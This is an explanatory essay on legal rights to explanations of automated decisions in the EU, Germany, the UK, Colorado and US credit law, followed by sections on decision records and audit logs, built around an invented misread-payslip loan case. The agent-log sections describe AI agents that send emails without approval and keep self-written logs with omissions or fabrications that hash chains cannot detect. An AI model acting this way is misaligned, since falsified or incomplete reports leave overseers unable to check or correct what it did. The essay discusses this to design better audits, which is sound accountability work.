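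The Court of Justice chose a different standard in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. It reasoned that people need the information to give their view and contest the decision, so they are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used, and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

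The loan shows why the Court's approach makes sense. If the lender sent the applicant its formula with 20 weights, she couldn't find the error without the values the lender had put into it. She could find it at once from those values alone. A full description of the process, from scanning the payslip to printing the letter, might not mention the 2,100 until page 30.

The word "actually" also matters, because Dun & Bradstreet could have described accurately how it scores people in general without explaining why somebody with a good score failed the check. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, reads the ruling as requiring an explanation that fits the individual case and lets the person verify that the data are accurate. An explanation that left out the applicant's recorded income would not meet that requirement.

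An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later. According to Rijo, the court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the standard.

### When a score counts as the decision

Dun & Bradstreet assessed CK, but the phone operator refused her. Article 22 can still apply to the assessment because the Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023) that the article covers scores the recipient draws strongly on. Before that ruling, according to Hubrig's legal commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the bank referred people who asked about a refusal to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision.

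The ruling left a practical problem, because customers can't see how a bank makes its decisions and so can't prove that it relied on the score. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, addressed this in four judgments on 21 October 2026.

Each of the four claimants had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the letters listed the stored data and the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the past twelve months. They also rated the risk from each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of a person's credit history. The claimants wanted to know how the method worked (Schebitz, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, 2026), and a regional appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more. The Federal Court set those rulings aside, and n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*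 (2026) reported that the Dresden court would have to hear all four cases again.

SCHUFA owes the fuller explanation only if a score was decisive for a decision with significant consequences, such as a refused contract. Curiosity about one's score isn't enough, so one headline fairly announced a victory for the data collectors. But where SCHUFA does owe the explanation, the 2023 letters fall short. It has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse simply by calling the method a business secret, so another headline was also fair in announcing a defeat for its trade-secret defence.

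The judgments leave the Dresden court to decide the level of detail. The claimants also have to rewrite two requests that the Federal Court found too vague, so even a sympathetic court may reject a request for "the algorithm" as too vague.

The Federal Court also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Its doubt is logical, since a score that no company receives can hardly have decided anything. But this creates a problem for consumers, because the score they can most easily look up may be one that nobody has to explain. CK had a similar problem with her good score.

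### The fine against Uber

The Dutch authority's fine of nearly 825 million euros is based partly on Article 22. According to the EDPB, the authority found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the low ratings continued. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority concluded that these were fully automated decisions, which the GDPR prohibits.

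Drivers can complain that no person looked at their case whether or not they committed fraud, although a proper review should help only those who didn't. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine. Until a court rules, a reviewer can cite the fine as the authority's reading of the law but not as settled precedent.

### The United Kingdom's new rules

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now make significant automated decisions for any lawful purpose unless they use sensitive data, such as information about health. They must give the people affected information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest it.

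The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), requires information about the particular decision, so a company can't just repeat its privacy notice. In the guidance's loan example, the applicant might need to know what data the system processed, what timeframe the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. In the invented case, the timeframe would show the mistake if the letter gave her income as "2,100, from a payslip for 1 to 15 June".

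The ICO also recommends a system that can produce an *audit trail*, a record of the key decision points and the factors considered at each. At the lender, the three decision points were when software read the payslip, calculated the score and applied the limit. The error happened at the first, so a trail that started with the score would miss it. The guidance uses "should" for this recommendation, but "must" for providing information about the decision.

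Human reviewers should have access to the "original facts" behind a decision as well as the data that the system used. For the applicant, this means the reviewer should see the payslip as well as the figure taken from it. Reviewers should also consider any new evidence, and they need the authority to change the result. Spot checks by the company don't count as human intervention, because the person affected by the decision has to be able to start the review herself. The company has one month to respond, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

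### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically while they run, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Unless another law requires the lender to keep records for longer, it could legally have deleted the log by the time an applicant complains seven months later.

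Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when an employee makes the decision with the system's help. It doesn't apply where another EU law already gives the person the same right.

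Article 86 will probably be of little use to a reviewer before December 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and companies don't yet have to follow the rules for those. According to cdbf.ch, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help courts interpret Article 86.

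### Colorado from January 2027

In May 2026 Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law, which had never been enforced, and passed a narrower one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law applies when an automated system's output materially influences a decision about matters such as loans, jobs, housing or public benefits, if the decision is made on or after 1 January 2027.

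A company that refuses someone has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It also has to explain her rights and tell her how to get more details, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data used. Those details could show the applicant that the lender took her income from a payslip, but not that it recorded the amount as 2,100. She would have to request the data itself separately.

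She could then have the income corrected, but not the 23%, because the law exempts predictions and scores from correction. A lender could therefore fix her file and leave the refusal in place. To get the loan, she would also need to use her right to human review and reconsideration.

The law's definition of *meaningful human review* is the part that would help her most. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained to do the job, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the categories of data it uses and the main factors behind the output. Someone who only checked that 23 is more than 20 would fall short of this standard, because considering the primary evidence would mean opening the payslip.

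The company owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could hardly argue that reading one payslip is unreasonable, but an employer with 50,000 rejected job applications might argue that reviewing them all is.

The law doesn't count "clerical" uses as material influence, and the lender could argue that the language model that read the payslip did only clerical work, because it copied a figure from a document. The applicant could answer that this figure changed the outcome. She would get a disclosure either way, because the law clearly covers the scoring model, but a lender that considered the copying clerical could leave the language model out of the disclosure.

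For at least three years, companies have to keep records that demonstrate their compliance. The law gives version identifiers and change logs as examples but doesn't mention the inputs to each decision. A lender could argue that it had kept everything required even if it had deleted the 2,100.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, an arrangement that ends in 2030. For the fiscal year in which the law takes effect, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of an extra employee, so an applicant shouldn't expect the state to investigate her case.

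The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure and human review by 1 January 2027, and the public has already commented on drafts. A lawsuit could leave the new law in force but unenforceable for a time. The AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explained in May that the challenge might continue against the new one. An order in that case bars the attorney general from acting on violations of either law that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

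### American refusal letters

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the reasons in American lenders' refusal letters to be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score, so "your risk is 23% and our limit is 20%" would not be enough.

If it used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau, so that the applicant can get the report and dispute any errors. That wouldn't help the invented applicant, since the error is in the lender's own file.

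Federal agencies have issued guidance on how lenders should apply the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B to complex models. Agencies can withdraw guidance without changing the law, as bank supervisors did with SR 11-7. A reviewer who wants reasons from a lender should therefore rely on the Act and the regulation, and check that any guidance either side cites is still in force.

Colorado accepts a federal notice in place of its own only if the notice also meets Colorado's requirements. A typical refusal letter with a reason such as "income insufficient for the amount requested" wouldn't meet them, because it doesn't mention any automated system. The lender could add a short statement that it used an automated system, with instructions for getting more information.

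### How the rules compare

| Rules | Data used | Factors and their weight | System's role | Route to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A copy, on request | How the company used the data, but not the formula | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | Human intervention |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, for the particular decision | Contributing factors | Yes | Human intervention, normally within a month |
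| AI Act, Article 86 | Only as part of the main elements | Main elements of the decision | Yes | None of its own |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Types and sources, with the data on a separate request | Main factors, for the human reviewer | Yes | Human review, if commercially reasonable |
| US federal credit law | Not in the refusal letter, unless a bureau's report was involved | Main reasons, without weights | No | Dispute of errors in a bureau's report |

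(The UK row follows the ICO's draft, which could still change.)

European law gives the applicant the most help with her data, and Colorado's law describes most precisely what a human reviewer has to do. The advantage of the American refusal letter is that the applicant doesn't have to request it. None of these rules clearly requires the lender to print the recorded income next to the reason for refusal, although the ICO's example comes close.

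The table also leaves out most of what a review file contains. Apart from her own data, these rules entitle the applicant only to a description, not to the validation report, the benchmark table or the prompt. A regulator or a court can usually demand those, but has to know that they exist and why they matter.

### Who has to produce the evidence

In Germany, a person who wants the fuller explanation from SCHUFA has to prove that the score was decisive, but the Federal Court made this fairly easy. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the person initially only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. A court will then presume that the score was the reason. Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. The judgments name six regional appeal courts that had required more proof from consumers.

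Suppose SCHUFA sends a bank a customer's score on 3 March and the bank refuses her a loan on 4 March. She doesn't need the bank's internal notes to get her explanation. SCHUFA could probably still rebut the presumption that the bank relied on the score, for instance by showing that the bank refused her because she had sent no proof of identity. If the bank had taken until September to refuse, she would find it harder to get the explanation.

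The invented applicant doesn't need this presumption, because the lender calculated the score itself. She has to establish that the income was wrong. Under the GDPR, a company is responsible for the accuracy of the data it uses and has to be able to show that it complies. The lender should therefore produce the payslip, the figure it recorded and the rule it applied. It makes sense for the applicant to add what only she has, such as her payslip for the second half of June, but she shouldn't have to prove how the language model made its mistake.

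American law requires more of her, since she generally has to allege a mistake first. Colorado's law partly removes this burden by requiring the lender to send its first disclosure without being asked. But it gives her no new right to sue, so if the lender sends nothing, she can complain to the attorney general or look for a claim under another law.

A lender may also reply that it can't explain a system it bought. Colorado requires developers to give deployers the information they need for their disclosures, and to tell deployers if they are withholding any. But a lender only has to pass on the details, such as the version number, that the developer has given it, so it may not have to name the version of the payslip reader. It would still have to give the applicant her own data, which it already has.

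### Trade secrets and security

Companies have reasons not to publish their scoring methods. Competitors could copy a model that took years to develop. Applicants could also raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers, for example by waiting until after the loan to apply for another credit card. The argument for secrecy is stronger for fraud detection, since a driver who knows which pattern of trips triggers a warning can avoid it.

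In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet relied on an Austrian provision that generally excluded access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* notes. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information is secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the Vienna court's list of scores could have done.

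Colorado's law lets the company make the first decision about what to withhold. A lender can withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the applicant that it is withholding something. The law also protects information whose disclosure would compromise cybersecurity, fraud prevention or checks for money laundering. It doesn't let an applicant who doubts that the information is secret have a judge examine it, so the exception is much easier to abuse than the European one.

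*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* welcomes the European procedure as a first step, but points out that consumers still have no direct right to the protected information. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant after recording only half her income, and a judge reads the lender's weights in private and sees that income counted heavily. The judge doesn't know what she actually earns, so could find the weights sensible and uphold the refusal unless somebody shows the applicant the recorded figure.

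Secrecy doesn't justify withholding the 2,100 figure from her, because it came from her own payslip and a competitor who saw it would learn nothing about the model. Uber could also have kept its fraud signals secret from drivers and still had an employee examine each case before deactivating the account.

### Explanations that comply without helping

Hubrig objects that the German judgments give people a right to see how they were scored only after the harm is done, when they have already lost the loan or the flat. In her view, this reduces a tool for controlling one's own data to a way of limiting damage. The criticism is fair for the weighting used in the score. But people can request a copy of their stored data at any time, which is more useful to someone with a wrong entry in their file. A German rule on scoring that took effect on 20 November may also narrow the gap.

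An explanation can arrive on time and appear to meet the legal requirements without helping the person who receives it, much like the general information SCHUFA gave people who asked why their scores had dropped.

The Court of Justice's suggestion can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant: "We used your income, your debts and your payment history. Your income counted most against you. With an income 600 a month higher, we would have approved the loan." This short, clear letter tells her which data the lender used and how far a change would have altered the result. Helbing would probably object that the applicant can't verify the data from it, but a busy official might well accept it.

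The lender got the 600 by subtracting her recorded income of 2,100 from the 2,700 it would have accepted. If it had printed either figure, she would have seen the mistake. Since it printed only the difference, she will add 600 to her real income of 4,200 and conclude that she needs to earn 4,800.

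## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

The lender's letter to the applicant included a difference of 600 but not the two figures used to calculate it. A reviewer can recover those figures if the lender kept a *decision record*. The lender makes this record when it takes the decision, and it covers the inputs, the rule, the system version, the outcome and the person responsible. Ordinary logs may hold only some of this information.

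### From the refusal back to the payslip

The reviewer starts by finding the case, which can be harder than it sounds. If the payslip reader, the scoring model and the letter software each use their own case numbers, she has to match their entries by name and time. She then recovers each input and its source, the versions of the software, the rule and threshold, the output, and whatever any person did with it. A good record for the loan would look like this:

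| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 4471, decided on 3 July at 10:42 |
| Income | 2,100 a month, which the payslip reader took from "gross pay" on a payslip for 1–15 June |
| Payment history | One missed payment, from a credit database, retrieved on 3 July |
| Payslip reader | Exact model release, prompt version 12, sampling settings |
| Scoring model | Version 3.2 |
| Rule | Refuse above a 20% chance of default, under the credit policy of 1 March, which the head of credit approved |
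| Output | 23%, refused |
| Human action | None before the letter went out |
| Documents on file | Payslip, refusal letter |

The reviewer reads the record backwards, starting from the refusal. The refusal follows from the rule, because the score of 23 is above the limit of 20. She then checks the inputs to the score. The missed payment matches the database. The income is recorded as 2,100 a month, but the same row gives its source as a payslip for 1–15 June, so 2,100 is half a month's pay. She can see this mistake before she opens the payslip. If the lender had saved only the number, she would have needed the payslip to find the mistake, and if the lender had also deleted the payslip, she would have had to ask the applicant for a copy.

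The reviewer can now rerun the scoring model with an income of 2,100, which should give 23% again. If it gives 19%, the record is missing something, perhaps an input or a version change. A result of 23% confirms that the record matches what happened, but not that the refusal was right. With an income of 4,200, the model gives 12%, so the mistake changed the outcome.

The lender may be unable to rerun the payslip reader because its supplier has retired that release, and even the same release can give different results between runs. If a rerun isn't possible, the lender should record why. The lack of a rerun hardly matters in this case, since the payslip and the figure are both on file.

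### Scores that nobody could recalculate

The Houston school district could not have checked its teachers' scores in this way. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the district rated teachers from 2011 to 2015 partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret from both the district and the teachers. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

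The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. The district admitted that it neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to, and conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores. The teachers' expert could not replicate them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. The court pointed out that a score could be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and that the district would not promptly correct a mistake even after it was found.

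The court used "accuracy" narrowly here, to mean whether SAS had applied its own method properly to the right test results. Whether the method measured good teaching was a separate question. The loan applicant's complaint is just as narrow, since she accepts the lender's rule and disputes one number.

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, the district had to give a teacher the reason for dismissal "in sufficient detail" to show any error in it. The court found that the evidence amply supported the teachers' claim that the district had not done so. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported in October that the district had settled. *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national teachers' union AFT, reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on these scores as long as teachers couldn't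 independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 in legal costs.

A private lender has no such constitutional duty. But it can have the same problem as Houston if it buys scores without getting the means to recalculate them, because it then can't answer a customer who challenges one. It is much easier to ask for those means before signing the contract.

### Deciding what to record

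Cobbe and colleagues call a system *reviewable* if the people responsible for it keep the records that others need to assess it. They take the idea from English administrative law, where courts generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process rather than whether it reached the best result. A decision-maker must consider all the relevant information, ignore irrelevant information, and avoid relying on incorrect facts. A court can often check this by examining the information used in the decision, without understanding how a model works.

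Their framework divides the life of a system into four stages:

| Stage | What it includes | A useful record in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing impacts, buying components | Who chose a language model to read payslips, and whether anyone asked about part-month pay |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Whether the tests included half-month payslips |
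| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The application record set out above |
| Investigation | Audits, disclosures | Earlier complaints about misread payslips, and what the lender did about them |

They insist on recording what actually happens at the decision-making stage, because daily practice often departs from the manual. A rule in the lender's manual that an employee must check every payslip doesn't show that anyone checked the one in question.

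They don't recommend recording everything, since a reviewer can miss the important entry among thousands of others. Information should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people likely to ask for it. These tests are sensible but leave a lot to judgement. For example, a lender that had never thought about half-month payslips might well have considered the pay period irrelevant.

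*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording where data came from, how each system processed it and where it went next. Tracing backwards from the refusal leads to the payslip reader, so an auditor knows to examine that rather than the scoring model. Tracing forwards shows where else the lender used the 2,100. If the lender had also used that figure to set her credit card limit, correcting only the loan file would leave the card limit too low. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) points out that people currently lose sight of data when it moves between organisations, which is a problem for any lender that buys scores from another company.

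Singh and colleagues describe two ways of capturing this information. Developers can write the recording into each application, which captures only what they thought to include. Or the operating system can record every flow of data it sees, which misses less but produces enormous, complicated records. Neither method records an employee's reasoning, so an employee who overrides a score has to write down why.

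### Reasons written afterwards

If the lender recorded no reasons, someone could still write some from the file after the complaint. American courts distrust such reasons when they come from public agencies. Under a 2020 Supreme Court decision that Brandes quotes, an agency may later elaborate on the reason it originally gave but may not add new ones. The Court explained that this rule makes agencies accountable, and that people who challenge a decision shouldn't have to respond to reasons that keep changing.

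Suppose a similar rule applied to the lender, and its letter had given "income insufficient" as the reason. The lender could later add that it had recorded an income of 2,100, because that elaborates on the same reason. But once the applicant had proved her real income, it couldn't reply that she had also moved house too recently. That would force her to start a new dispute, and the lender might then give yet another reason.

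Readers can't tell whether a reason written after a decision is an honest account or a rationalisation, because its author already knows which outcome needs defending. Language models make this worse because they can produce a plausible reason for almost any refusal in seconds. Brandes therefore expects the deciding authority to make the record when it issues the decision. An employee's note is also much better evidence that she thought about the case if she wrote it before the letter went out rather than after the complaint.

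### Ten questions for a record

Brandes calls a record *sufficient* if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the documents it cites can explain the decision, *bound* it (see the limits of what it may be relied on for), re-derive it, and challenge it. If the decision can't be re-derived, the record has to include the exact reason.

These uses lead to ten questions, each included because a record that left it unanswered would fail at least one use. The last two columns of the table show how Brandes applied the questions to the EU's public database of content-moderation decisions.

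| Question | Needed to | Can the EU database hold the answer? | Full answers in 25 real statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | No | 0 |
| On what material did they decide it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Yes | 25 |
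| Under which rule, and applied how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes | 7 |
| What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | All four | Yes | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | Bound | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | No | 1 |
| Can someone re-derive it, and which parts can't they? | Re-derive | No | 0 |
| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge | No | 0 |

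The loan record described earlier doesn't cover several of these questions. For instance, it should include a note that the refusal doesn't show that the applicant can't afford a smaller loan, in case another department reads "refused" that way.

The most revealing question is why the matter was not already settled. Brandes thinks an ordinary log is enough if nothing was unsettled, and the lender would probably have put its refusals in that category, since a fixed rule requires refusal at 23%. But it was not settled whether 2,100 was a monthly income, and the lender treated that as a fact because software had entered it.

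Brandes then tested how much of this a computer can check, using three invented records: a disputed label in a dataset, permission to publish an image, and a flag on a changed clinical-trial entry. Brandes made 164 altered versions of these records, each with one defect. The automatic check built into Brandes's own record format rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, each of which had an empty answer, a missing field specific to the subject, or a broken link between parts, such as a rule that relied on evidence the record didn't list. It also accepted a record in which all 19 of the main answer fields were blank.

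Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so this result was guaranteed. For the same reason, 51 out of 164 isn't an estimate of how many bad records a format check would catch in practice. The blank record is stronger evidence, because one example is enough to prove that a record can pass a format check and contain almost nothing.

The 25 real statements come from content moderation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account has to give the user a statement of reasons. It also sends a version without personal data to a public database, which held more than 4.7 billion statements in mid-November 2026. Brandes put the database's platforms in random order and took one statement from each until there were 25, nearly all from 2 November. A language model graded them and Brandes checked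 the grades.

Every statement named the platform that had decided and described the restriction. Only seven gave a specific feature of the item as the reason, and only one met a stricter test that required a fact about that particular item. In that case, the platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement.

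None of the 25 named a way to challenge the decision, but the public database has no field for that information. The Act requires it in the statement the user receives, and Brandes didn't see those statements, so they may have included it. The sample is also very small, no independent person graded it, and nobody has tested whether reviewers do better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one. Brandes doesn't claim that a sufficient record would satisfy any law.

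### Good records of wrong decisions

Brandes separates four properties that are easy to confuse. *Conformance* means the record is complete in form, which software can check. *Adequacy* means the answers are specific enough to use, which a person has to judge. The five example records supplied with Brandes's format all passed the software checks, but their sections on how to challenge a decision were worded identically, even though one record concerned a disputed label and another the admission of software. *Fidelity* means what the record says about the decision is true. *Merits* concern whether the decision was right.

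The decision was wrong, but the loan record is accurate, because the lender did use an income of 2,100 and apply a limit of 20%. When a lender has made a mistake, a reviewer should hope for an accurate record like this one, because she can use it to find the mistake. If the lender had edited the income field after the complaint, the record would no longer show how the refusal came about.

Suppose somebody changed "None" under human action to "Payslip checked by an underwriter, 10:40". The record would be just as complete and even more specific, and it would pass every automatic check. Brandes similarly rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement in the record for the disputed label, and the false record passed all four checks. To show that no underwriter had checked the payslip, a reviewer would need evidence from outside the record, such as login data showing that nobody had opened the file that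 morning.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Some organisations keep logs that reveal tampering. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who changes an old entry has to change every later one to hide the change. If an outside party holds a copy of a recent fingerprint, the owner can't secretly rebuild the chain. However, a hash chain doesn't reveal events that nobody logged.

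Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log written only by the audited party can't show that it is complete. For example, an organisation might claim that a person approves every email its AI agent sends. Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, both approved. If it also sent a third that nobody approved, and that email is left out of the log, the log would be identical and its signatures equally valid. A reviewer who reads only the log can't tell the two cases apart, so she can't safely conclude that the claim is true.

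The reviewer needs a second record that the audited party doesn't write. In Zhao's worked example, every outgoing email passes through a mail gateway run by another team. The gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log has three. The reviewer still can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. Zhao would record that email as undecidable and name the missing evidence.

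A claim that an agent sent no email without approval is much easier to disprove than to support. One email that the agent certainly sent without approval disproves it, but supporting it takes evidence about every email. Zhao reports an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, and a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

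The loan applicant could run into the same problem. Suppose she says she also uploaded a letter from her employer, but the lender's log has no entry for it. Proving that nobody altered the log wouldn't show whether she uploaded the letter. If she kept the automatic receipt for her upload, she has a second record that the lender can't change.

### When an agent takes many steps

The lender's software always ran the same steps in the same order. An AI agent could choose whether to ask for another payslip, search a company register or write to the employer, and in what order. A reviewer then has to know what the agent decided at each point as well as its final output.

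*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes recording the goal, the versions of the policies in force, the circumstances at the time, the options the agent considered, and why it rejected the others. In the paper's running example, a compliance officer asks for a report on a dataset, and a policy restricts where the data may go. The options include a summarising service in the United States, a cheaper cloud model and the organisation's own computers. A log of the completed steps would show which option the agent used, but not whether it had considered a permitted alternative.

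In a test of a prototype, the fuller record contained enough information to answer all six audit questions, while a conventional log of approvals and rejections contained enough to answer two. Chernov chose the questions, and the test used published rules for computer systems. The test didn't measure how the prototype generates or ranks options, so it shows that such a record is possible but doesn't show that the record captures everything an agent does.

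In the loan case, a rejected option could be the most useful entry in the record. If the record showed that an agent had considered asking for the second June payslip and decided against it to save time, the reviewer would know to examine that decision.

In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email, but the separate system that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that someone using the account clicked a button. If the policy requires a person to approve each email, a system other than the agent should record each approval with the exact recipient and attachment.

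*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) suggests checking statements before they enter the record. The software would reject any statement written by a language model unless it was linked to evidence or labelled as an assumption for a person to approve. Each statement would also carry the model version, the prompt version, the documents retrieved and any human edits. The check would stop an agent from recording an invented income with no source, but if the entry read "monthly income: 2,100, source: payslip", somebody would still have to open the payslip to confirm the figure.

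### What record-keeping costs

Detailed records also affect the people who have to keep them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who work with algorithmic systems. Automatic record-keeping was in place at 87% of their organisations. Of the 58 who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details.

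But 23 respondents had seen employees resist or try to evade record-keeping. One described people who made mass changes to information to meet their targets and reversed them after the audit. Almost half said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, which gives employees a motive to make the records look good. The researchers recruited the respondents online, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages may not apply to banks. Still, a lender would be wise to keep records for reviewing decisions separate from those it uses to judge its underwriters, and to log every later edit.

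Storage is a smaller problem for this lender than for many others. At a megabyte each, 10,000 payslips would be about ten gigabytes, which costs very little to store. By contrast, Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that can generate gigabytes of audit data in minutes. An agent that logged every step could create similar volumes.

Privacy is harder to deal with. A payslip can reveal someone's employer, tax details and bank account, and a thief who got into the archive would have thousands of them. Data protection law also limits how much an organisation may keep and for how long. But deleting too much can protect the organisation instead of the people in its files. Chappidi and colleagues mention a police face-recognition system that deleted images of people it didn't recognise, to protect privacy. The deletions made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

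The lender could compromise by keeping the income, the pay period and a digital fingerprint of the payslip file, and deleting the file itself once the time for a review has passed. In a later dispute, the applicant could resend the file, and a matching fingerprint would prove it was the one the lender had read. This works only if she kept the original file, since a new scan of the same payslip would have a different fingerprint.

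## Evidence that can reverse a decision

A reviewer who has the payslip and the decision record must still judge whether they justify overturning the refusal. Much of the evidence a team brings to a review can cast doubt on a decision without showing that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues try to identify the evidence that does show this by asking what would oblige a lender committed to its own rule to change its answer.

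Evidence that can reverse a decision is for someone who contests a refusal. She thinks her real chance of repaying the loan was good enough all along, so only the lender's answer has to change. Someone who seeks recourse might instead pay off a debt, which would change both the lender's answer and her real chance of repaying.

### Four levels of challenge

The framework ranks challenges by how much they prove. In the loan case, from strongest to weakest, they are:

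| Level | What the applicant would show |
|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | She would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | Her true record, under the lender's own rule, leads to approval |
| Somewhere contestable | The lender's system gives the wrong decision for some record close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for some record close to hers, even if the decision is right |

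Only the top two levels concern her own case. If her file is accurate, a decision that is epistemically contestable is also contestable at the two levels below, but not the other way round. A decision that is contestable at the top level is not necessarily contestable at the levels below. For example, the man with a 30% risk might well have repaid, even though the lender's rule correctly refuses him.

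Her file is inaccurate, which makes the ranking wrong. The decision to refuse her was therefore wrong even if the model scores every similar record correctly. An expert could find no errors in the model and truthfully report that it works.

### What an odd explanation proves

People often judge explanations by rules of thumb. They expect similar people to get the same answer, and they expect a higher income to help. An explanation that conflicts with such a rule seems to give them grounds for a challenge.

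In a German credit dataset, Freiesleben and colleagues found a case where a model refused an applicant's request for a loan of 1,344, but a counterfactual explanation showed that it would have approved 1,382. LIME, which estimates how each input affects the score near one case, also estimated that a larger loan would help this applicant.

If the two requests deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be the hypothetical approval at 1,382, in which case the person has no claim to a loan. The example is also extreme. It uses the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and a model that was right for 68% of people in data where approving everybody would be right for 70%.

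They also construct a case in which the refusal is correct even though the model is faulty. A lender approves anyone its model gives more than a 50% chance of repaying, but for people whose true chance is below 50%, the model's estimate is twice the true figure. A man with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while a very similar person with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The man can correctly argue that the other person's approval shows an error, but his own refusal was still right because his true chance is below 50%.

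LIME can reveal even less. In the same example, the model's estimate falls as the true chance rises above 50%, so people with true chances of 60% and 65% get estimates of 80% and 70%, respectively. LIME would show this backwards relationship, but the lender correctly approves both people.

The paper makes a similar argument about Anchors, a tool that finds a set of conditions under which a model almost always gives the same answer. An Anchor might show that the lender refuses nearly everyone with a long loan and a low bank balance, while the applicant thinks that good savings should be enough for approval. The argument is weaker here because the counterexample involves a person whom the rule of thumb doesn't cover. If good savings were enough and she had them, her own refusal would be wrong. She could show that without the Anchor, but she would have to prove the rule about savings, which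 is much harder.

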